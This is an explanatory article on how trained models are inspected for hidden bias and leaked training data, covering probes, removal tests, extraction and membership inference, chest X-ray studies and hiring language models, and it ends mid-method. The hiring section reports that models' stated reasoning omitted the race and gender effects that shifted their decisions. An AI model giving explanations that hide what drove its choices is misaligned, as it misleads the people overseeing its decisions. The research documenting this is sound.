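# Inspecting trained models for hidden bias and leaked training data, and how far such inspection can be trusted

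## What inspecting a trained model means and what a finding must show

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the function on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to those answers. The finished model may score loan applicants, detect disease in a scan or write text. Its makers normally judge it by counting its errors on a test set, a batch of examples kept out of training. Investigators can also inspect the model by examining its weights, the intermediate results it computes on its way to an answer, or examples they get it to generate. They do this to look for hidden bias, leaked training data and faults that the test set missed.

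### What there is to look at

Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which compute in layers, and a cut between two layers divides such a network into two functions. In the notation that Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, use, written here in lower case:

z = g(x) and r = h(z)

Here x is the input, such as a scan or a job application, and r is the output. The list of numbers z is the model's representation of x, and its entries are called activations. Because h receives only z, the input can affect the output only through z, so much inspection concentrates there. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes DenseNet-121, an image network whose last representation before the output has 1,024 entries. The final layer multiplies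 each entry by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability.

The weights stay the same for every input, and reading them one at a time rarely reveals much. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, that engineers can often delete all but a small fraction of a network's weights with little loss in performance, so any given weight may do nothing of interest. Activations change with each input, so researchers can study what they respond to, but a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites z as a longer list with only a few non-zero entries, and it is meant to produce entries that a person can label one by one.

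Investigators can generate examples in two ways. With a classifier, they can freeze the weights and optimise the input, altering an image step by step to make a chosen output or activation as large as possible. With a model that produces text or pictures, they only need to sample outputs and study them.

All this takes more work than running a test set, but a test set reveals only the faults that its own examples trigger. If every wolf in the test set stands on snow, a classifier that detects snow can score perfectly. A good score also doesn't show what else the model has learned. In *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, an early statement of the problem, Shmatikov and Song looked at the layers of a network that had learned to tell male from female faces. Its lower layers also separated the faces by race, which was irrelevant to the task and would never have shown up in the network's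 accuracy.

### What people look for

If an employer deletes the gender column before training a model to rank job applicants, the first names on the résumés still reveal most applicants' gender. A feature like this is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex or age that law or ethics restricts using in decisions) without naming it. Proxies can also be spread over many features, none of which reveals much alone. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives browsing history as an example. It measures the strength of proxies in a dataset by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features.

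Memorised data is a different worry from bias. A language model trained on a company's e-mail might complete "you can reach me on" with a real customer's phone number. This need not involve any unfairness, and the model may do its job very well.

The last target is the ordinary bug. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model in fact relies on a tag the hospital prints on its images, so it would fail at another hospital. The tag is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

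### Encoding, use and subgroup gaps

The standard tool for finding a protected attribute inside a model is a probe. An investigator collects inputs for which the attribute is known, runs them through g, and trains a small classifier to predict the attribute from z. Saying that the model encodes the attribute means only that the probe beats chance on fresh examples. Parikh and colleagues add that the result depends on the evaluation data as well as the model, so the same network can encode sex for one hospital's patients but barely encode it for another's.

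A model can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose a representation has two entries, where z₁ rises with fluid around the lungs and z₂ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the output is h(z) = 3z₁ + 0z₂. A probe will predict sex perfectly from this representation, but the output doesn't use z₂. Glocker and colleagues made this argument after other researchers found that probes could predict race from the representations of chest X-ray models and inferred that the models were likely to use it. They replied that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show use, like a diagnostic test with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity".

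Their phrase slightly overstates what probes can do, since a weak probe can miss information that is there, as Räuker and colleagues note. Probes can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis, run on a dead salmon in a scanner, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper ran a simple probe on BERT, a language network, with random weights and no training. From the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, the probe still predicted better than chance whether the sentiment was positive. The remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy and report only what the trained model adds. Another control, from Hewitt and Liang and summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State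 Equivalence* (2026), gives each word a random label, measures how well the probe learns those labels, and subtracts that score from the real one.

A model uses an attribute if its output changes when the information about that attribute changes or disappears, so showing use requires an intervention. The best-known procedure is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021. The investigator fits a probe, deletes the direction it relies on from z, and repeats this with new probes until probes of that type fail, then runs h on the remaining representation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the checks needed to make the result meaningful. The output has to get worse, and by more than it does after the removal of an equal amount of random information, and it should recover when the investigator puts the attribute back.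 A related method, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, is to copy the relevant part of z from one input into another and check whether the output changes accordingly.

These experiments can also mislead. Networks are redundant, and *Dead Salmons* cites cases in which removing a component changed nothing because other pathways compensated, so a null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. Removal can also take out too much: if a disease looks different in men and women, removing information about sex may remove information about symptoms. It would be better to change the patient's sex, hold everything else fixed, and compare the predictions, but Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, doubt that this has a clear meaning for a medical image. Sex affects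 the body in many ways, and someone must decide which of those effects to change along with it and which to hold fixed.

A subgroup gap is a difference in accuracy or error rate between groups of people. Measuring one requires labelled test data but no inspection of the model's internals. Of the three notions, it is the closest to harm, and the other two do not imply it. A gap can arise even if the model does not use the attribute, for example because denser tissue makes scans harder to read in one group. Removing the attribute can also create a gap. If z held no information about group membership, the model would have to return positive results equally often in every group. If a condition affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, the two groups' error rates would then add up to at least 20 percentage points.

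Parikh and colleagues saw this happen on Dutch, a standard benchmark of tabular records. When they forced the representation towards independence from the protected attribute, the probes' score fell from 0.77 to 0.52, close to guessing, but the gap in error rates between the groups rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The model also became worse overall, with its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) falling from 0.90 to 0.71. Anyone who used the probe to measure fairness would have counted this as a success.

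### Four ways of speaking about leaked data

People also confuse several privacy terms. Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training examples, beyond the general patterns they share with others. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) say that a language model has memorised a passage from its training data if it assigns that passage an unusually high probability. Extraction is a narrower term for getting a generative model to output a training example, usually by prompting it with the words that came before.

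Reconstruction means computing training examples from the weights, and it applies even to a classifier that outputs only labels. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), on copyright and generative AI, uses the word more broadly for any means of recovering training data, including prompting. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes reconstruction from model inversion, an older technique that produces an image typical of a class. A typical face for the label "Anna" may resemble Anna without being any photograph from the training set.

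Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. Training lowers a model's error on its training examples, so in the simplest version the investigator guesses that a record was included if the model's error on it is below some threshold. This doesn't reveal the record's contents, but it can still do harm. NIST gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone took part reveals their diagnosis.

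Extraction demonstrates memorisation, and memorisation implies membership, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains. The reverse inferences do not hold. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, notes that successful membership inference shows that the model retained something about the record, but not what it retained. Failure to extract a passage is no evidence that it was absent from training, because the model may have trained on the passage without memorising it, or may have memorised it in a form that the chosen prompts do not bring out.

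### Why successes are not enough

Reports on inspection tools tend to start with the problems the tools caught. To judge how far to trust an alarm, readers also need the false positive rate (how often the tool raises an alarm when there is no problem) and a rough idea of how common the problem is.

Take 1,000 models, of which 5%, or 50, have a certain flaw. A tool that catches 90% of flawed models flags 45 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 950 sound models, that makes 95 false alarms. So 45 of 140 flagged models have the flaw:

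(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

About two in three of this tool's alarms are false, even though most people would call it accurate. A perfect catch rate would raise the share of correct alarms only to 34%, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise it to 83%. The share of models that have the flaw matters just as much. In a trial where half the models have it, 90% of the tool's alarms would be correct, and a reader who applied that figure to ordinary models would trust its alarms far too much.

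A clean result looks more reliable. Of the 860 models the tool passes, only 5 have the flaw, if the 90% catch rate holds for these models. But a model's owner may be able to make its explanations look harmless, so a clean result is weaker evidence when the model comes from someone with a stake in the outcome.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, show that an auditor can find most flaws and still have poor precision. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, made 24 copies with one deliberate flaw in each, and had GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, audit every model three times. The auditor could only send queries and read predictions, not inspect weights or activations, but precision is calculated the same way for both kinds of audit. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also listed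 at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models. If any listed problem counts as an alarm, and one model in twenty is flawed, fewer than 6% of the alarms would point to a flawed model, barely better than the 5% expected from picking models at random.

That reading is somewhat harsh. Liu and Yang checked 1,089 of the reported problems against the models and 60% failed, but most of the failures described something real but small. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was also listed first. A user who read only the first item would therefore do far better on flawed models, but would usually still see a problem reported for a clean one.

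Claims about leaked text need the same discipline. A capable language model told to repeat a passage will do so whether or not it has seen the passage before, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that the success rate is equal for training text and other text. Their general remedy is to run the identical procedure on comparable text that the model cannot have seen, and to use the result to set the threshold for an alarm. In a more realistic test on Wikipedia articles, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 7.54% of training passages for ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The rate was about 1.84% for passages outside its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were just predictable prose.

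### Confirming and discovering

Testing a specific suspicion is very different from searching for problems without one. An investigator who suspects that an X-ray model relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to some images, remove it from others, and compare the outputs. This is confirmation, a single test of one hypothesis with a false positive rate that can be set in advance. Discovery is a search without a prior hypothesis. An investigator who tests 1,000 internal features for a link with race, each at a 5% false positive rate, should expect about 50 hits even if no link exists. A hit from a search is therefore only a hypothesis, which needs separate confirmation on data not used in the search.

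Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. When the concept is an input to the task ("does this text mention dogs?"), simpler methods beat them. In one evaluation on 113 yes-or-no tasks, classifiers built on a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers built on the original representation. When the concept is the output ("which concepts predict that people click on a headline?"), a sparse autoencoder provides a list of candidates, which a simple classifier can't do. Their case for discovery is plausible, though it is easier to list candidates than to find ones that hold true.

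Inspection promises to find problems that a test set wasn't designed to catch, but the evidence that it does so is limited. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools had identified comparatively few previously unknown bugs. Researchers also test such tools on models deliberately trained with a flaw, but this provides only partial evidence of discovery, because the people who plant the flaw often tell the investigator what kind of thing to look for. Liu and Yang's prompt, for example, named the three kinds of problem they had planted.

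Liu and Yang also ran a more open search. The auditor extracted 601 medically unexpected relationships from the clean stroke models, and Liu and Yang tested each one on patients who had joined the trial later. Of the 601 relationships, 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Discarding the candidates that had already failed on the training data raised the rate to 33%, but a conventional regression scan with the same filter reached 30%.

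## Chest X-ray models that encode a patient's race and sex

Radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and most assumed the images didn't contain it. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. Differences in age, sex, disease and build didn't explain this accuracy. Body-mass index alone predicted race at about 0.55, barely better than guessing, and models given all four factors reached only about 0.65. No single region of the image explained the accuracy either.

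Gichoya and colleagues worried that a network trained to find disease would also pick up the signal for race and make race-specific errors, which radiologists couldn't catch because they don't see race in the image. They stressed that predicting race was not the problem in itself. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), tested whether a disease-detection network does pick up this signal. The network was trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital that most of the later studies also use. A probe predicted race from the network's representation at 0.86.

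As in the earlier example with sex, a probe can get a score like this even when the diagnosis gives the attribute no weight. In the same example with race, z₁ measures fluid around the lungs from 0 to 10, and z₂ is 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients. Model A computes the score z₁ + 0z₂, model B computes z₁ + 2z₂, and both report disease at a score of 5 or more. A probe can't distinguish the models because they share the same representation, but only model B uses race in its diagnosis. For a patient with a fluid reading of 4, model A gives a negative result regardless of race, while model B gives a negative result if the patient is White and a positive one if the patient is Black.

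Model B also shows why the choice of accuracy measure matters. It adds two points to every Black patient's score, so it ranks the patients within each group exactly as model A does. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, each group's AUROC is the same under both models, even though the models' error rates differ.

### What a probe finds in networks that never saw a patient

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, ran the race probe on networks that had little or no chance to learn about race. On CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, the probe scored 0.78 at picking out Black patients when run on an ordinary disease network. It scored 0.79 on a network trained only on White patients' X-rays, 0.78 on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 on one with random weights. Training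 on photographs can't have taught a network to detect race in X-rays. The signal is in the images, and the probe can pick it up from general-purpose visual features. A high score is therefore very little evidence of what disease training added.

Toolkits that bundle many detection methods have a similar weakness. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, tested one on artificial representations that contained no group signal, and three of its methods gave a false positive every time. On CheXpert, between six and eight of the 13 methods flagged sex, depending on the network. Without the three unreliable methods, the count fell to between three and five of ten. Even a correct detection would mostly be evidence of encoding, because the toolkit defines a shortcut as group information that remains in the representation after accounting for the disease label.

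Glocker and colleagues then asked how much of the reported subgroup gap came from the models. They set one threshold for all patients so that the overall false positive rate was 20%. For the label "no finding", a false positive means declaring an ill patient healthy. The models made this error for 23% of ill Black patients in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. But the Black patients in both collections were younger on average and had different rates of disease from other groups. The researchers therefore resampled the test sets with replacement so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. The false positive rate for Black patients fell to 20% in CheXpert and 21% in MIMIC-CXR.

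A gap between Black and White patients remained for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. On the rebalanced CheXpert set, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients. Its AUROC was also slightly lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87), so a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the gap.

The resampling experiment shows that differences in age and disease rates are enough to produce most of the "no finding" gap, even if the network has no internal rule that refers to race. But hospitals don't rebalance their patients, so if those patients resemble the original test set, the network will still miss more illness among Black patients.

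To look for such a rule, the researchers trained a second network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the first, which could mean either that race and sex don't help with diagnosis or that the first network already encoded all the useful information about them. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which representations vary most. In the joint network, sex lay mainly along the first direction, disease along the second, and race along the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles to one another, so the network could predict disease without using the directions that encode race.

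In the ordinary disease network, plots of the same kind showed no visible pattern for race or sex. Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that the network used race. They were right to be cautious, because statistical tests found that the network's effusion scores were distributed differently for Black patients, and plots can miss weak relationships, as they warned. They also never changed the information about race inside a trained network to see whether the diagnosis changed, so their results can't show whether the network used race.

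### Turning the encoding up and down

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, altered training to vary how strongly a network encodes a patient's age. They gave the network two outputs, one for a disease and one for age, both computed from the same representation. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce the errors of each output, but they multiplied the adjustments from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the representation to carry more information about age, and a negative factor pushes it to carry less. With 25 factors and five random starts for each, they obtained 125 networks that differed mainly in how strongly they encoded age.

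For each network, they measured how well a probe could predict age and how steeply the error rates for the disease changed with age. If the networks that encode age more strongly also tend to be less fair, they count this as evidence of shortcut learning, which they define as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without making it much more accurate. This definition allows for legitimate uses of age, which is a risk factor for many diseases.

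The researchers tested the method on data for which they could predict the result. They removed images from a public US National Institutes of Health collection to make a biased training set, in which patients with effusion were about 11 years older than the rest, and a balanced one, in which the ages matched. The rank correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.67 with the biased data, 0.22 with the original data, and close to zero and not statistically significant with the balanced data.

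Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained on the two altered datasets, choosing those whose age probes were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, so that all of them encoded age about equally well. Error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data. A probe score alone would not have distinguished a nearly fair network from a very unfair one.

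They also applied the test to race. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert, networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the networks that encoded race less were fairer than the original and just as accurate. This is better evidence than any probe score that information about race affects diagnoses, because the investigators changed the encoding themselves.

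The method produced a different result for a network that diagnosed acne from skin photographs. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed many more cases in older patients. These conditions are consistent with a shortcut, but unfairness did not rise significantly with encoding. Brown and colleagues concluded that the gap probably had another cause, such as a different appearance of acne in older skin. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.07) was close to the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that counted as a detected shortcut for effusion in the original data. The test also applies to a way of training networks, so it doesn't establish what any single network does, and it doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut causes.

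### Thousands of models, and other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a link between encoding and subgroup gaps on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnostic task, the protected attribute, the training algorithm and its settings. They probed the networks for the protected attribute and compared error rates between pairs of groups, such as Black and White patients, or patients over 80 and those under 40. They counted false positives for "no finding" and false negatives for diseases, since these errors leave ill people untreated.

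Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in detecting effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting pneumothorax, which is air around the lung. Yang and colleagues took this as confirmation that the networks use demographic shortcuts, although they acknowledged that a network can encode an attribute without using it. The correlations don't prove that the networks use shortcuts, because something else could affect both measurements. For example, a training setting that makes a network learn less detail could make the attribute harder for a probe to detect and also narrow the gap, without either one causing the other.

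Their attempts to correct the gaps provide somewhat stronger evidence. One method trains the network against an adversary that tries to predict the patient's group from the representation, so the network learns to hide this information. Another gives more weight to the group on which the network does worst. Both could close the gap in missed cardiomegaly between the oldest and youngest patients, which had been about 20 percentage points, while keeping overall accuracy similar. However, in the "no finding" task, the reliability of the fairer networks' probabilities differed more between groups.

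The improvements often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five other X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and compared fairness there with fairness on the Boston data for 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five of the 16, networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. One network trained on Stanford data wrongly labelled sick patients healthy at almost the same rate for men and women on that data. On the Boston data, the rate for women was 3.9 percentage points higher than at Stanford, and the rate for men was 0.8 points higher.

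Choosing the network with the smallest gap in the developer's data turned out to be a poor rule for a hospital that can't test networks on its own patients. Across 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps on average. Encoding can therefore help a hospital choose between models, even though it is poor evidence that a model uses the attribute.

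Similar patterns appear in foundation models, which are pretrained on large collections so that others can reuse their representations. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared one such model with an ordinary disease network, testing for differences between patient groups along the main directions of each representation. Ten of 12 comparisons were statistically significant in the foundation model and four of 12 in the ordinary network. Classifiers built on the foundation model also had larger performance gaps between groups. Their performance on effusion, measured by a combination of detection rate and false positive rate, was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average over all groups. The network with more group differences in its representation was therefore also the one with larger performance gaps,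 but with only two networks this would happen half the time by chance.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports about them. A probe scored 0.78 at identifying Black patients, while three radiologists identified race only slightly better than chance. CheXzero's rate of missed disease also varied more between demographic groups than radiologists' rates did. The investigators suggested that the encoded demographic information might explain the missed diagnoses, but they didn't test this by removing it.

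### Taking an attribute out of the representation

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed the encoded patient information. They used 230,697 frontal X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR and examined 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records, such as heart failure and diabetes. The classifiers had to detect ten findings, including effusion and cardiomegaly. The main analysis covered six models, none of them pretrained on MIMIC-CXR. Four were pretrained on general images, one on biomedical images with captions, and one on another institution's chest X-rays.

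The researchers kept each model frozen and repeated the following procedure, which they call residualisation, for all 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model:

1. Compute the representation z of every image, train a linear classifier to detect the finding from z, and measure its AUROC on patients kept out of training.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts each entry of z from the attribute a. The result, ẑ(a), is the part of the representation that the attribute accounts for. For a two-valued attribute such as sex, it is essentially the average representation of each group.
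3. Subtract this part to get z̃ = z − ẑ(a). The groups now have practically the same average representation.
4. Train a new linear classifier on z̃ with the same settings, and measure its AUROC.

The difference is the classifier's dependence on the attribute:

dependence = AUROC(z) − AUROC(z̃)

The table gives averages over the six models, with dependence also averaged over the ten findings.

| Attribute | Encoding (AUROC of a linear probe) | Dependence (drop in AUROC) |
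|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.009 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict but contributed almost nothing to disease detection. Of the 24 attributes, the models depended most on heart failure, although they encoded it less clearly than sex or race. Race ranked 14th. The ranking was almost the same in all six models, despite their different designs and training.

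The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding predicted dependence much better than encoding strength did. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio. If 30% of patients with heart failure have effusion and 10% of other patients do, the odds are 0.30/0.70 and 0.10/0.90, and the odds ratio is about 3.9. A ratio of 1 means no association. The absolute value of the ratio's logarithm accounted for 50.6% of the variation in dependence, and encoding strength added only 0.6 percentage points among the two-valued attributes. This is probably because heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, and a classifier for these findings detects the same signs.

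Race doesn't fit this account very well. On average, race and age were about equally associated with the findings (0.24 and 0.23 on the logarithmic scale), but the dependence on age was 0.012, eight times the dependence on race. Kim and colleagues explain that the association with race is concentrated in a few findings and comes largely from accompanying illnesses. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

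Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing attributes narrowed the subgroup gaps, measured as differences in AUROC. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered overall AUROC by 0.026 but left the gaps between the sexes and between age groups almost unchanged. For race, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC among four groups. It averaged 0.069 across nine models, the six main ones and three additional ones that had trained on related X-rays. In the six main models, removing race changed the gap from 0.071 to 0.070, and removing the two heart conditions as well widened it to 0.079. CheXzero, one of the additional models, had a gap of 0.059 and a dependence on race of only 0.0013. The researchers concluded that encoding, dependence and subgroup gap are three separate quantities.

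### How far the removal test goes

Kim and colleagues describe dependence as an association and don't claim that it measures what causes a prediction. Model A from the toy example gives race no weight, but it can still show a positive dependence on race. Suppose illness is more common among the Black patients in the dataset, so that the fluid reading z₁ averages 6 among them and 3 among White patients. Residualising race subtracts these averages. An ill Black patient with a reading of 5 then has −1, and a healthy White patient with a reading of 4 has 1, so the healthy patient ranks above the ill one. Such reversals lower the AUROC, which gives race a positive dependence. Some of the 0.018 for heart failure may arise in the same way.

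A dependence close to zero is also hard to interpret, because step 4 trains a new classifier, which can compensate for the missing signal by relying on other parts of the representation. The procedure therefore measures how well a classifier can do without the linear signal for race. Measuring how the first classifier used that signal would require keeping that classifier unchanged and giving it the altered representation.

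The removal is also incomplete. After residualisation, a small neural network still predicted sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91, better than the linear probe had done beforehand. The linear classifiers in this study couldn't use the information that remained, but many hospital systems retrain the whole network, and a retrained network could. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment for five attributes with a nonlinear method of removal. The classifiers again depended least on sex and race, but their dependence on heart failure was now only about five times that on race, compared with 12 times in the linear test.

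Removing race from the representation barely changed the gap between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070, but this is weak evidence about whether information about race contributes to unequal error rates. The removal subtracts the same amount from the representation of every patient in a group. With a linear classifier, this shifts all of the group's scores equally and leaves their order unchanged, as with the two extra points in model B. The AUROC within the group can't change unless the retrained classifier has different weights, so the gap was almost certain to stay about the same. This objection doesn't apply to removing heart failure, which varies within each racial group.

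The size of the race gap is also hard to interpret, because it is the best of four noisy scores minus the worst. That difference will be above zero even if a model serves all four groups equally well, and some of the groups were small. Averaged over models and findings, the four groups' AUROCs lay between 0.752 and 0.767, so no group was consistently much worse off, as Kim and colleagues point out. The differences between racial groups and between age groups were larger at a fixed threshold, which a clinic would need for making decisions, with gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false positive rates.

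Nearly all of this evidence comes from one Boston hospital with many emergency and intensive-care patients. In a limited check on Stanford data, removing race again had almost no effect, while a gap between racial groups persisted. The researchers couldn't test whether odds ratios predict dependence in the Stanford collection because it lacks the linked diagnoses. In both collections, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If doctors systematically misdiagnosed one group, the labels would contain the same mistakes, and Glocker and colleagues note that resampling can't correct for that.

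### Do Yang and Kim disagree?

Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that encode a patient attribute more strongly have larger gaps between groups. Kim and colleagues reported in 2026 that how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor guide to how much its predictions depend on it, and that this dependence is a poor guide to the gaps. Both studies worked mainly with MIMIC-CXR, so the hospital can't explain the difference, but both findings can be correct because the studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared networks that encode the same attribute more or less strongly, while Kim and colleagues mostly compared attributes within the same model. A network may encode sex far more clearly than heart failure and rely on it far less, even if, among many networks, those that encode sex most clearly have the largest gaps between men and women.

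The two studies also measured gaps differently. Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold, which change when a model raises or lowers the scores of a whole group. Kim and colleagues' removal experiments tracked AUROC within groups, which stays the same under such a shift. If a network used race the way model B does, the effect would show up in the gap Yang and colleagues measured but not in the one Kim and colleagues measured.

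Finally, Yang and colleagues trained entire networks to detect disease, so training could strengthen whatever information about race helped predict the labels. Kim and colleagues instead added a linear classifier to frozen models, most of which had never been trained on medical images. X-rays already contain information about race, as the photograph network showed, and a frozen model will retain some of it whether or not it helps with the diagnosis.

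Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) help to separate these explanations in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. Like Yang and colleagues, they compared models that encode the same attribute to different degrees, but they did so by attaching several kinds of classifier to a frozen foundation model. Stronger encoding did not go with larger gaps, and the classifiers that drew on the model's early layers encoded race most weakly but had the largest gaps. So the correlation that Yang and colleagues found doesn't hold for every way of building a classifier, and training the whole network may produce it.

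Researchers could test that hypothesis by applying residualisation to fully trained networks like those of Yang and colleagues, keeping the original classifier, and counting the missed diagnoses in each group at a fixed threshold before and after. Kim and colleagues retrained one of their models and found that its representation changed considerably, but they left open whether the separation between encoding and dependence persists.

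## Race and gender inside language models that judge job applicants and patients

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited information about race and gender inside language models that screen job applicants, without any retraining, and compared the decisions before and after. They had an advantage over the X-ray researchers because changing the name on a résumé changes the candidate's apparent race but not the qualifications. This let them establish that race affected the decisions before they edited the model.

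### Hiring decisions and the reasons the models gave

Karvonen and Marks presented each of 111 real résumés of IT workers under names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White, male or female candidate. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to interview the candidate, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. They tested leading commercial models of mid-2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and four smaller open-weight models.

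With a short, generic prompt, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: a company name such as Meta or General Motors, a location, text from the company's careers page and, in some tests, a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps then reached 12 percentage points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with a single instruction. They favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps persisted when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text, so those passages can't have been the main cause. The prompts still lacked a detailed job description, and real hiring systems may show larger or smaller gaps.

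The models' written reasoning revealed none of this. When Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the gap disappeared under the Meta prompt but returned once they added the top-10% instruction. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also found none when they read Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning on the 63 résumés for which the demographic signal had changed the decision. One of these résumés came from an IT specialist with a military background. The model recommended an interview under the name Tamika Williams, writing that the candidate's skills would transfer to the private sector, but gave the same background as a reason for rejection under the name Todd Baker.

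A single pair like this is weak evidence of bias, because a different White man's name might also have flipped a borderline decision. The overall pattern in that test is much stronger evidence. Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models without looking inside them. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, it rewrites applications to make the attribute more or less prominent, and a statistical test checks whether decisions shift in one direction. The researchers then discard any attribute that the model under test cites as a factor in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

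On the résumé dataset that Karvonen and Marks used, five of the seven models showed an unstated preference for women and five showed one for Black candidates, mostly of 3 to 5 points. But the researchers discarded many other effects of race and gender because the models' answers mentioned race or gender. One race-related attribute came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers to unaltered applications and 6% of GPT-4.1's.

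### Moving every activation to a midpoint

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models while they ran. Their method, affine concept editing, takes four steps. For race, with z standing for the activations at one layer, they are:

1. Run the model on short machine-written decision scenarios, separate from the résumés, and average z over all the words in the White and in the Black versions. This gives two group means, m₁ and m₂.
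2. Subtract one mean from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation σ, which keeps the most variable entries from dominating: d = (m₁ − m₂)/σ. Then rescale d to length 1 and call the result u. This is the direction for race.
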